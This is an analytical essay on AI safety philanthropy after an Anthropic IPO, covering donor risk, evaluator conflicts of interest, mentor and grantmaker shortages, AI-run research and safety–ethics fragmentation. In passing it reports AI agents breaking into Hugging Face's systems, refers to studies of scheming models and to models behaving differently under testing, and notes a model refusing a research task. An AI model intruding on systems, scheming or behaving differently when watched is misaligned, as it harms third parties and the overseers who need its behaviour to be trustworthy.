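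Some grantees say they have already spread their risk across several funders. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, announced its plan to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The announcement lists five main supporters: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a think tank at Georgetown University) and the AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI argues that this mix protects its independence and would help it survive a change in any one funder's plans.

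Having five donors protects reasonably well against one losing interest, but less well against a fall in AI shares, which could hit several of them at once. Tallinn was an early investor in Anthropic, Good Ventures reportedly holds a large stake in it, Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, backs the AI Safety Fund.

### What the AI listings could add

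Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that he compared this to the yearly spending of four or five Gates Foundations. The figure is a projection from a model, assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, and covers all causes. If 2% of the money went to AI safety, the field would receive $800 million a year, more than the rough minimum for 2026.

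Anthropic met its half of Berger's condition on November 19, 2026. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* put the company's value at $1.5 trillion and described charities preparing to expand. Three streams of giving could follow from the listing:

- The company has committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. At $1.5 trillion, they are worth $75 billion. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.
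- Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity.
- About half of the employees take part in a programme in which Anthropic matches the shares they pledge to charity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, an Axios article, reported a match of three to one for early staff.

Anthropic estimates that these commitments together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Those shares are worth $300 billion at the same valuation.

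Hardly any of the money in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is earmarked for AI safety. Anthropic set up the fund for things it does not already do, and its own safety research continues inside the company. Its examples of spending are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to specific groups of people, and it singles out workers whose jobs AI disrupts. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic controls where the money goes, though it has ruled out lobbying and political donations.

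The founders and employees can choose their own causes. Some have close ties to effective altruism, which has treated AI safety as a priority for years, so a fair share of their giving may well go to the field. But effective altruists care about other causes too. *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million* (Fore, July 2026) describes how a tech podcast prompted the donation, which was meant to improve the lives of farm animals. The sum was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives in a typical year.

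Paper wealth can be slow to turn into grants. The OpenAI Foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson valued at about $130 billion. It plans to give away $1 billion in 2026, less than 1% of that value, and only part of the money is for AI safety.

Suppose Anthropic's fund paid out 5% of its assets, or $3.75 billion, each year. US law requires that rate of private foundations but not of a company like this one. If a tenth of the payout went to AI safety, the field would gain $375 million a year. It would gain nothing if Anthropic spent the whole payout on displaced workers, as its announcement partly suggests.

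### What happens if AI shares fall

AI safety lost a major donor when FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The FTX Future Fund had opened that February and made $32 million in AI safety grants, all by August. After the bankruptcy, many organisations had to return money they had received since mid-August.

In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, asked several people who know the field how likely frontier companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's model Claude and added that the true chance might be higher. That estimate is unreliable, but a crash is clearly possible. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI, as the OpenAI Foundation and the companies' employees certainly do. If so, a crash would make the field's old and new donors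 poorer at the same time.

At a $1.5 trillion valuation, the Anthropic fund would be worth $75 billion, and an 80% fall would cut it to $15 billion. That is still about thirty times what donors are likely to give AI safety in 2026, so the field could end up better off than before if the owners of this wealth wanted to spend it on safety. Existing foundations are more exposed if they have made commitments assuming that their shares will keep their value.

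Another of Chen's respondents suggested that a crash might not matter much, because it would probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly and safety funding was less urgent. This is partly right, since money would be plentiful when the danger was greatest. But shares can also fall for reasons that don't slow AI progress, such as a price war or a government decision to favour a competitor. And a research group that has dismissed its staff cannot easily rehire them when progress speeds up again. Donors could reduce the problem by selling AI shares early and buying other assets, though they would miss any further rise.

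### Who pays for independent scrutiny

Some safety organisations examine companies whose shares fund their donors. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside investigators. A $36 million grant from Coefficient funds Redwood. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its budget now depends on the market value of the companies being examined.

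Kevin Bass, a blogger, turned this into a much stronger accusation. In a post on X, Bass (2026) said that Good Ventures held Anthropic stock worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that this was most of its portfolio. Bass argued that METR, which assesses Anthropic's models, depends on organisations that Good Ventures funds and therefore cannot risk harming Anthropic. Bass concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic大瓜被扒出* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, put the post's audience at nearly six million and noted that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had shared it.

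The figures are Bass's own, and the conclusion would not follow even if they were exactly right. Anthropic cannot stop Good Ventures's payments in the way that an employer can stop a salary. METR would also feel little of the loss if Anthropic's shares fell. A damning report that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would cost Good Ventures $770 million on Bass's figures, but METR's budget is a tiny part of what the foundation supports. A foundation worried about its endowment would have a stronger motive to prefer gentle evaluators, and it would act on that preference when choosing grantees, which is hard for outsiders to see.

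The donors' other grants suggest that they are not giving to protect their investments. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Yet he wants to support causes including speed limits for AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could make Anthropic less valuable.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, makes a more careful case using SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The article identifies Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and an observer on Anthropic's board. It adds that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its rating methods, and that SaferAI has no published policy on conflicts of interest. SaferAI has issued three downgrades, which suggests that its ratings are not simply friendly, but the article objects to the arrangement itself. An institute that evaluated a company's drug would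 have to disclose funding from an early investor in that company, even if its reports were harsh. No regulator requires such disclosure in AI safety.

AI safety organisations can have social as well as financial ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Funding from a new donor with no AI shares would not fix any of these problems.

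Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This rules out an evaluator that owns Anthropic shares. It is less clear how the rule applies to an evaluator whose main donor owns them, which is the case that critics worry about most.

Evaluators could settle part of the argument by publishing their funders' holdings with each report, as medical journals ask authors to disclose payments from drug companies. They could also refuse grants from any donor with most of its wealth in the company they are assessing. Refusing would be expensive while so few donors support the field, but it would get easier if people whose money comes from outside AI started to give.

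## Whether money or people now limit the field

Donations to AI safety have grown faster than the number of researchers, so experienced people may now be scarcer than money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that 13 funders will give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. The estimates count some money twice, but $500 million still seems a very cautious minimum for 2026. Coefficient Giving alone has set aside $1 billion for catastrophic risks.

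### Three meanings of "underfunded"

People who call AI safety underfunded can mean at least three different things:

- Companies spend far more on making AI capable than anyone spends on making it safe.
- Spending is small compared with the harm that the research might prevent.
- Another dollar would buy useful research that nobody is doing now.

Safety research clearly receives less money than capabilities research. Whether its funding is also small relative to the harm it could prevent depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, but even a small probability would make it small. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, lowering its probability by one in 10,000 is worth $10 billion.

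A donor can't tell from either comparison whether to give more. Suppose the world spends $1 million a year on detecting whether a model has noticed that it is being tested, and four people do this work. Developers spend thousands of times as much on training the models, and missing one deceptive model could cost billions, so the subject is underfunded by both comparisons. A donor offers another $20 million. But the four researchers already have salaries and computers, nobody else knows the subject well enough to lead a project, and the company that owns the model won't let more outsiders examine it. Most of the $20 million would go unspent or pay for weak papers.

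The reverse also happens. Cancer research receives a great deal of money, and a good proposal can still go unfunded.

Economists would say that the invented subject has little absorptive capacity, meaning that it can spend only a small amount of new money well in a given period. But the same $20 million spread over ten years could train students and pay the four researchers to teach them. People who say that AI safety can't use more money usually mean that it can't use the money this year.

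### What another $1 billion would buy

For illustration, if a researcher costs $300,000 to $500,000 a year, including computing and office space, an extra $1 billion would pay for about 2,000 to 3,300 people for a year. That is two to three times the number of people in the field in 2025.

If one experienced researcher can supervise four newcomers, the new people would need 500 to 830 supervisors. McAleese counted 604 full-time technical researchers at all levels of experience, so nearly all of them would have to stop their own work. Even if each supervisor took eight newcomers, the field would need 250 to 420 supervisors.

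Donors can also spend the money on hiring experienced people from industry, buying computing power or enlarging organisations that already work well, rather than on newcomers. According to Manifund, Coefficient made a single grant of $160 million to an organisation called Resolution in 2026, and is giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years.

Two funding rounds in 2026 also suggest that smaller projects were still short of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but recommended $63 million for 115 grants after Dustin Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn as a donor. Lightcone Commons raised its estimate from $15 million to $25 million to about $45 million. Evaluators in both rounds evidently found more projects they were willing to support than the organisers had planned for. They may also have lowered their standards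 as the money grew, and it will take a few years of results to find out.

### Fellowships and the training pipeline

Most newcomers to technical safety research now enter through fellowships, where they usually spend a few months on a project under a mentor. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish in 2026, about twice as many people as the whole field employed in 2025. These figures are one person's rough estimates, based partly on unpublished research.

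Several programmes also take fewer fellows than they have room for. A programme with thousands of applicants and empty places may lack applicants who meet its standard, mentors with time to spare, or staff to read the applications, but it does not lack money for stipends. Reviewers at the larger programmes have very little time for each application, and even good selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so these programmes probably reject some people who would have done well.

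The acceptance rates understate an applicant's chance of getting in somewhere, because people apply to several programmes at once. Someone with a 3% chance at each of ten programmes would have about a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. Programmes look for similar things, so the real chance is lower, but 3% is still a poor guide to it.

Fellows far outnumber new jobs. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, the technical field adds about 130 people a year, or one for every 15 to 20 fellows. The real number of fellows per job must be lower, because some people do more than one fellowship, others join universities or company teams that McAleese missed, and hiring has probably sped up with funding. MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. If that were true of every programme, the class of 2026 would add 1,600 to 2,000 people.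 But MATS is unusually prestigious, and short or remote programmes probably place a smaller share of their fellows.

What newcomers learn depends on which mentors are available. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg, who had been applying for safety positions mostly without success, collected the projects and mentor streams of MATS and three other programmes. Garg described each project as a bet on where the field should train its next researchers. The programmes don't always teach the skills employers want. Few teach AI security, for example, although AI companies asked for security skills in nearly half of their positions on one large job board.

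Policy work has perhaps 15 to 20 fellowships of its own, with several hundred fellows a year. Some government jobs require a particular citizenship or a security clearance, and many require living in Washington or Brussels, which can rule out much of a large applicant pool.

### Mentors, managers and founders

Employers and training programmes both report that mentors are scarce. In interviews with MATS, hiring managers said they wanted newcomers who could contribute without much supervision, because they had too few senior people to supervise them. This shortage explains how thousands of people can finish fellowships while organisations still complain that they can't hire.

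Research managers seem to be especially hard to find. They keep several projects on track and help researchers develop, and they don't have to be outstanding researchers themselves. Organisations also struggle to find senior operations staff to handle work such as finance and recruitment, and can't easily grow without them. The evidence here is thinner and comes mostly from a few interviews and unpublished hiring data.

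There is hardly any data on founders. Nobody has published a good count of how many safety organisations start each year or how many survive, and incubators don't seem to have reported a lack of promising candidates. A shortage of leaders could easily go unnoticed, because researchers often take over leaderless organisations out of duty. The field also gives its researchers more status than its managers, unlike most companies, where people compete to become the boss.

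The largest donor seems to think that founders are scarce. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for people to start ambitious safety organisations, and refers to "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". It offers grants of $200,000 to more than $200 million. A funder that advertises such sums to people who have not yet started anything presumably has more money than good proposals, at least for large projects.

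Most of this evidence comes from a few organisations that train people or give out grants, chiefly MATS and Coefficient. They know the field well, but they tend to see its problems as ones that more training or grants would solve. The shortage of mentors may also be partly a shortage of money, because more senior people might move to nonprofits if the pay matched that of frontier companies. However, hiring a mentor away from a company's safety team does not give the field an extra one.

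### Grantmakers and the coming money

Someone also has to decide where donations go. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that 30 to 60 people worldwide made these decisions for AI safety. If the number were still that low, each would have to allocate about $30 million to $60 million in 2026.

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expects a new AI grantmaker there to direct more than $30 million in their first year. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, he warns that if Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually stays in an account for another year. 80,000 Hours discloses that Coefficient is its main funder, but other funders have also complained of too few staff, and some show signs of strain. In November 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had only three publicly named people working on AI resilience, and it had still not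 published a list of the $130 million in grants it was finalising in June. The chief executive of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's operating company said the fund's enlarged round had caused confusion and delays.

But grantmaking capacity can grow quickly. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and Coefficient tripled its technical safety team. Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles in October 2026, which is odd because it can't make grants as fast as it wants to. It may have just finished hiring, or its senior staff may have no time to train more people.

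Adding grantmakers helps only if there are good projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical grants when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had limited its giving. But when his team looked for opportunities it had been missing, it was "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to start. This is why grantmakers now also recruit founders and suggest projects. For example, 80,000 Hours reports that Coefficient gave seed money to two researchers who were leaving a major AI company, and that it would probably have lost them if it had decided more slowly, because both had other offers.

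Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, modelled what happens when much more money arrives. In the base case, which includes only the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders, the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and then stays about level. The field can use only $0.92 billion well in 2028. About $20 billion has accumulated by the end of 2032, and the field can't use each year's full amount until 2033.

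Chuzeville calls this a scenario rather than a forecast, and two of its inputs look wrong in opposite directions. The model puts 2025 funding at $0.22 billion, though Coefficient alone gave about $0.41 billion that year. A narrower definition of AI safety may explain some of the difference. But Manifund's total for 2026 is already twice the model's estimate of what the field can use in 2028, so either that estimate is too low or funders are already giving more than the field can use well.

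On the other hand, capacity in the model grows 16-fold between 2028 and 2035, or almost 50% a year, while technical headcount has grown at only 21% a year. If capacity grew at 21% a year from $0.92 billion, the field could not use $6.84 billion a year until about 2038.

Donors could wait while the field trains people. The risk of waiting depends partly on how likely AI companies' share prices are to crash, which is the first of the grantmaking questions Chen published in November 2026. If there is a 10% chance of an 80% fall, a donor who holds only AI shares would lose 8% to crashes on average, before counting any gains, which is a modest loss in exchange for avoiding many bad grants.

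A stronger reason to hurry is that AI may become dangerously capable before the field is ready. A donor who expects such AI by 2030 gets little from a field that won't be ready until 2033.

One of Chen's respondents suggested asking AI for the odds of a crash, because AI systems now forecast better than people. Funders could also use AI for other parts of their work, such as a first reading of proposals. So far they have been cautious. People who run fellowships mostly distrust AI screening, except to reject obvious mismatches, and Project Tailwind discards submissions that appear to be AI-generated.

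### When AI does the research

All of these calculations assume that more research requires more researchers, which is becoming less true. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. It used eight open-ended machine learning tasks, some close to safety research, such as modelling human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported back, and the model then chose the next one. Each run could use up to 40 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip. Twenty-four human experts had the same coding agent and budget, and their best attempt at each task served as the baseline.

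Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score, Opus 5.5 would typically need about 17. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert.

The best models' efficiency at reaching a good result has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Progress beyond that point has been slower. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

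The tasks were also easier than much real research in some ways, since scoring was quick and reliable and nobody had to decide which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two earlier Claude models on four tasks, efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The best human experts measured how much results varied between identical runs before trusting an improvement, but Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated a run to check.

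Jaffe and Sherburn found no new invention in any of the 540 official AI submissions they classified; the work tuned, combined or modified known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the result doesn't show that people still have to supply the original ideas. Forty hours on one chip may not leave much room for invention.

If AI makes experiments easier to design and run, checking them becomes a larger share of the work. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, according to *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu. The scientists also reported a drift towards safer questions and substantial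 time spent verifying AI's output. These are the scientists' own impressions, and most of the researchers who collected them work for Google, which sells AI tools. But usage records give a similar picture. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 1,819 academics using ChatGPT followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise.

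Safety researchers seldom have to wait for cell cultures or clinical trials, so physical experiments delay them less than they delay most scientists, but the need to check results slows them at least as much. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that AI will speed up disciplines at different rates, depending on how far they can automate validation. Theoretical computer science has moved fast partly because software can verify proofs.

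AI safety has both kinds of problem. A researcher can score a defence against adversarial prompts in minutes, but has no comparable way to score whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere, as Apollo's inconclusive test of Claude 4.6 showed. When AI does the safety research itself, someone also has to make sure that the system has not slanted the results, by accident or otherwise.

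Automation therefore reduces the need for people to run routine experiments, which is how many fellows start, and increases the need for people who can tell whether a result is right. Employers already say that AI has shifted their hiring towards senior staff. This makes the mentor shortage worse in the short run, and may also make it worse later, since senior researchers all start as juniors. But each senior researcher can now direct far more experiments, so the field may need fewer new people than the $1 billion illustration implies.

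### Computing power and access compared with headcount

Some of this evidence supports the view that computing power and model access now matter more than the number of researchers. In TasteVal, the chip for a full 40-hour run cost $100, which is about 1% of the cost of a human run and more than a third of the cost of an Opus 5.5 run. Most of the rest of the Opus 5.5 cost was for using AI models, which is also a computing expense. As AI takes over this kind of work, a laboratory spends most of its research budget on computing and can use new money without hiring anyone.

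Access matters because many safety questions concern particular models, including ones that companies have not released. Adding outside researchers won't help answer those questions if none of them may examine the models. Ordinary access to the newest models has limits too. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and researchers who need to write attacks or handle dangerous material could meet more refusals unless a company gives them a version with fewer safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues more broadly that science needs new ways to give researchers access to AI agents.

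But the same experiment shows how much computing power good judgment can save. OpenAI's older model o1 had an efficiency of only 0.07, meaning the human experts could match its final score with about 7% of the computing power. The tasks also needed only one chip, which most university groups could afford to rent, so computing power is not the obstacle for research on that scale.

Making use of access also takes people. METR had about 31 technical staff in 2025, and each company that gives it access needs several of them for weeks or months. Permission to examine three more companies would do little good without more evaluators who know what to look for. Computing power also does little for much of the policy work, which makes up almost half of the field.

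The view is therefore right about experiments that AI can run and software can score, where more chips and better access would produce more research almost immediately, but wrong about work that depends on judging an ambiguous result or choosing the right question. A donor with $10 million for defences against adversarial prompts could sensibly spend most of it on computing. If the money were for better tests of deception, the donor would do better to hire a few people who have built such tests, even if they can't start until next year.

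## What fragmentation means and how it has been measured

People in AI safety often complain that fragmentation wastes money, for example when a donor pays for better tests of deception that another group has already built. But they use the word for at least four different problems, and each needs its own evidence.

### Four problems with one name

- Groups don't work together. One test is to count joint papers and compare the number with what random choice of co-authors would produce, or with the number in another science.
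- Groups repeat each other's work without knowing it. To test this, specialists could take a random sample of papers and look for earlier, uncited papers that had already done the same thing.
- Nobody keeps a shared record of who is doing what. Here one could list projects known from private sources, including abandoned ones, and check how many a newcomer would find in the public maps of the field.
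- Groups publish in separate places. The test is how often work in one place cites work in the other.

A field can have any of these problems without the others. For example, two laboratories that never write a paper together may still read everything the other publishes. The remedies also differ a lot in cost, since a missing record needs a database and somebody to maintain it, whereas a lack of joint work might need a new institution. Some repetition is useful, such as when a second group deliberately checks a surprising result.

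Random choice of co-authors is a very demanding standard. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) applies it to AI preprints in general and finds that papers with both university and company authors usually make up 15 to 25% of the total, well below what random mixing predicts. But if 70% of authors worked at universities and 30% at companies, and every paper had four authors picked at random, about 75% of papers would be mixed. I doubt any science looks like that, because people mostly write with colleagues at their own institution. Almost any field would fall short of this standard, so the size of the shortfall matters more than its existence.

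### The network of safety and ethics authors

The most detailed measurement of fragmentation is in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller. It covers the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies issues such as fairness, accountability and the harm that AI systems already do.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They listed 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and found 11,831 papers that used at least one. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

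Each paper's score was the share of its matching terms that came from the safety list. An abstract that mentioned "reward hacking", "red teaming" and "algorithmic bias" would score two thirds and count as mixed. Only 609 papers were mixed, while 2,874 used safety terms alone and 2,959 used ethics terms alone. Authors were scored in the same way, from all their papers together. The co-authorship network, which links two researchers if they have written a paper together, included the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

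In this network, 83.1% of links joined authors in the same camp. This share, called homophily, would have been about 51% if authors had ignored the camps, so links between camps were roughly a third as common as expected by chance.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how much the connection between the camps depends on a few people. They traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 230 people, appeared in 88.1% of these chains. The abstract gives a similar figure for 5% of papers, but the detailed results count authors.

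Every co-authorship network has a few very well-connected people, and many chains pass through them whatever the subject, so this result may not mean that the link between the two communities is fragile. To account for this, Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was, assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, and repeated the calculation 1,000 times.

| Share of safety-to-ethics chains | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
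| --- | --- | --- |
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 81.8% | 77.5% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing the 200 best-connected authors | 50.8% | 47.5% |

The real network is only slightly more concentrated than the shuffled ones, and removing the hubs damages both in much the same way, so the fragility is mostly a feature of co-authorship in general. The change in homophily is better evidence that the hubs matter. Homophily rises from 83.1% to 90.7% when the 400 best-connected authors are removed, which suggests that they co-author across the camps more than others do.

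The chains between authors suggest a smaller divide. They connect 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The gap is real, but even fewer pairs of ethics authors are connected (15.0%), while pairs of safety authors are connected most often (23.6%). By this measure, safety is better connected internally than ethics, which weakens the case for citing the study as evidence that safety research itself is scattered.

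### How much the design exaggerates

The 83.1% is probably too high, because an author's label comes from the same papers that create the links. A ten-author paper full of safety terms pushes all ten authors towards the safety label and creates 45 links among them. Nearly all of those links will count as within one camp, whatever the ten think of ethics research.

Under a strict reading of the definitions, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot be linked, because any paper they wrote together would count towards both their scores and at least one of them would no longer be pure. The cross-camp links must therefore involve mixed authors, whom the calculation presumably assigned to the side they leaned towards. The 2,328 mixed authors make up 51% of the regular authors in the network and use the vocabulary of both camps, so the camps are not completely separate.

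Shuffling the authors' labels doesn't solve this problem, because the inflation comes from the connection between a paper and its authors' labels, and shuffling breaks that connection. A fairer comparison would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute the authors' labels.

Roytburg and Miller built a second network that largely avoids the problem. It links two papers if they share an author, and it labels each paper using only that paper's own terms. Homophily in this network is 71.2%, compared with roughly 50% expected by chance. The field is still divided by this measure, but less than the headline number suggests.

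The labels also depend on vocabulary. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, though both can mean making an opaque model understandable, so a researcher's choice of synonym could change which camp they are assigned to. In a trial on 225 papers of known type, the keywords identified 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, and its decisions agreed well with those of human readers, but the keywords were still used to sort the remaining papers into camps.

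Some of these errors would hide a divide, because random labeling errors make any two groups look more mixed than they are. *Whose Safety?* (2026) uses vocabulary more carefully, as something to study. It analyzes 69,290 abstracts and, among other things, checks whether papers about harm to people describe that harm in the language of safety or of ethics.

The choice of conferences probably makes the divide look smaller than it is. Ethics has its own conferences, and two of them supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. Safety has no real equivalent and publishes much of its work online. Roytburg and Miller sensibly excluded preprints because nobody had reviewed them and many would later appear at a conference anyway. But this leaves only the safety researchers who already submit to mainstream venues, and those who write only for safety forums probably have fewer ties to ethics.

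*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) did include preprints. It compared 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, many of them from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. The model put 95.4% of the papers in the category "disengagement". Of the other 163, 72 acknowledged the other field but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to bridge the two, and 32 attacked the other field.

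The 95.4% figure is less dramatic than it looks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper counts as disengaged if it simply doesn't mention the other field. Someone who has found a faster way to detect harmful prompts has little reason to discuss bias in hiring. I suspect papers on one safety topic rarely engage with other safety topics either, and it would help to measure how often they do. The 59 bridging papers are more informative because they show how little work there is on problems the two fields share. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found several such problems, including transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

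### The distraction and scoping arguments

People in AI ethics often say that talk of extinction is a distraction. They argue that money, talent and attention are limited, so devoting them to speculative catastrophes leaves less for people whom AI systems already harm, many of them in marginalised groups. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because fairness is postponed until someone has dealt with future risks.

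The argument is strongest for political attention. A parliament with time for only one AI bill in a year will not pass one on automated hiring if it chooses catastrophic risk. The argument is weaker for money, because most large donors to AI safety came to the subject out of fear of a catastrophe, and few would otherwise have paid for audits of hiring software. The argument also assumes that catastrophes are unlikely or far away, which safety researchers dispute. Loss of control is harder to treat as purely hypothetical now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's systems.

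Safety researchers complain in turn that ethics research is too broad, and that it may recommend "justice" or "inclusivity" without telling an engineer what to change in the model or its training. This is a fair criticism of some statements of principle, but much less fair to research on fairness, which has produced exact definitions. One requires a lending model to approve creditworthy applicants from two groups at the same rate. Some harms also can't be fixed by changing the model. Making facial recognition more accurate doesn't address the objection that police shouldn't use it at all. The criticism of vague goals also applies to safety researchers who want to align AI with "human values."

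Roytburg and Miller think these two arguments lie behind the gap in their network. That is plausible, but co-authorship data can't show why people didn't write together. Different training and separate conferences could produce the same gap among researchers who don't disagree. Among other remedies, Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly. Both camps could use it without first agreeing about extinction risk.

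### Forums, personal ties and rediscovered methods

The usual complaint within AI safety is that the field is insular. This insularity comes from its publishing habits and its concentration in London and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Many researchers publish first on LessWrong, a discussion site, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 preprints, and used software to sort them by similarity. Theoretical work, including work on governance and human values, tended to appear on the forum, while applied work on language models and on systems that learn by trial and error tended to appear as preprints. The forum posts usually had one author or a small team, but some preprints had more than 60 authors. Part of that difference arose because the forum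 didn't let all users list co-authors until 2019.

These figures describe the field before ChatGPT, and applied work has grown a great deal since. Even in 2022 the two channels overlapped, with no sharp divide between their subjects. Still, a computer scientist who read only conference papers would have missed much of the theory.

Joining the discussion can also be hard. According to Transformer, a researcher has to earn "significant trust" from existing members to become a member of the Alignment Forum, and a job in alignment is not enough. In 2023 David Krueger, the Montreal professor, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for avoiding academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy, but not that the forums check research better.

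Fragmentation probably leads some researchers to repeat others' work. Researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability (working out what computations a model performs internally) "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Nobody seems to have counted how often this happens, though the sampling test would take little work. Until someone runs it, the complaint shows that established researchers are annoyed and that some duplication probably occurs, but not how much effort the field wastes.

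People who share friends and assumptions may also make the same mistakes. The publication Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, quotes researchers who compared studies of scheming AI with studies of ape language 50 years earlier. They worried that a small, overlapping set of authors, already convinced that dangerous AI was near, would read too much into what models did. Ten papers reporting scheming are weaker evidence if the same few people designed most of the tests.

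Defenders of the field's habits cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Formal review has also worsened, as overworked reviewers hand papers to ChatGPT. Working with people they already trust also saves researchers time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than a stranger he would have to check.

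Speed is a good reason to publish online before review, but not to publish only on a forum, since a preprint appears almost as quickly and reaches people outside the community. It also doesn't justify skipping the search for earlier work, which takes an afternoon, or a few minutes with an AI system. Relying on trust is easier to justify when a project involves dangerous information or access to an unreleased model. For ordinary research, it mostly helps people who already have friends in the field, and the field loses able strangers whom nobody had time to vet.

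### What a newcomer can look up

The complaint that the field lacks a shared record was fair in 2023 but is less so now. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the third annual edition of a volunteer index, organises about 800 links by research agenda, up from about 300 in the 2024 edition. Its compilers went through every Alignment Forum post and every preprint on alignment that year. It also tracks work that didn't succeed, which is harder to find than work that did. Manifund's *Trace* uses public sources to build a searchable database of grants.

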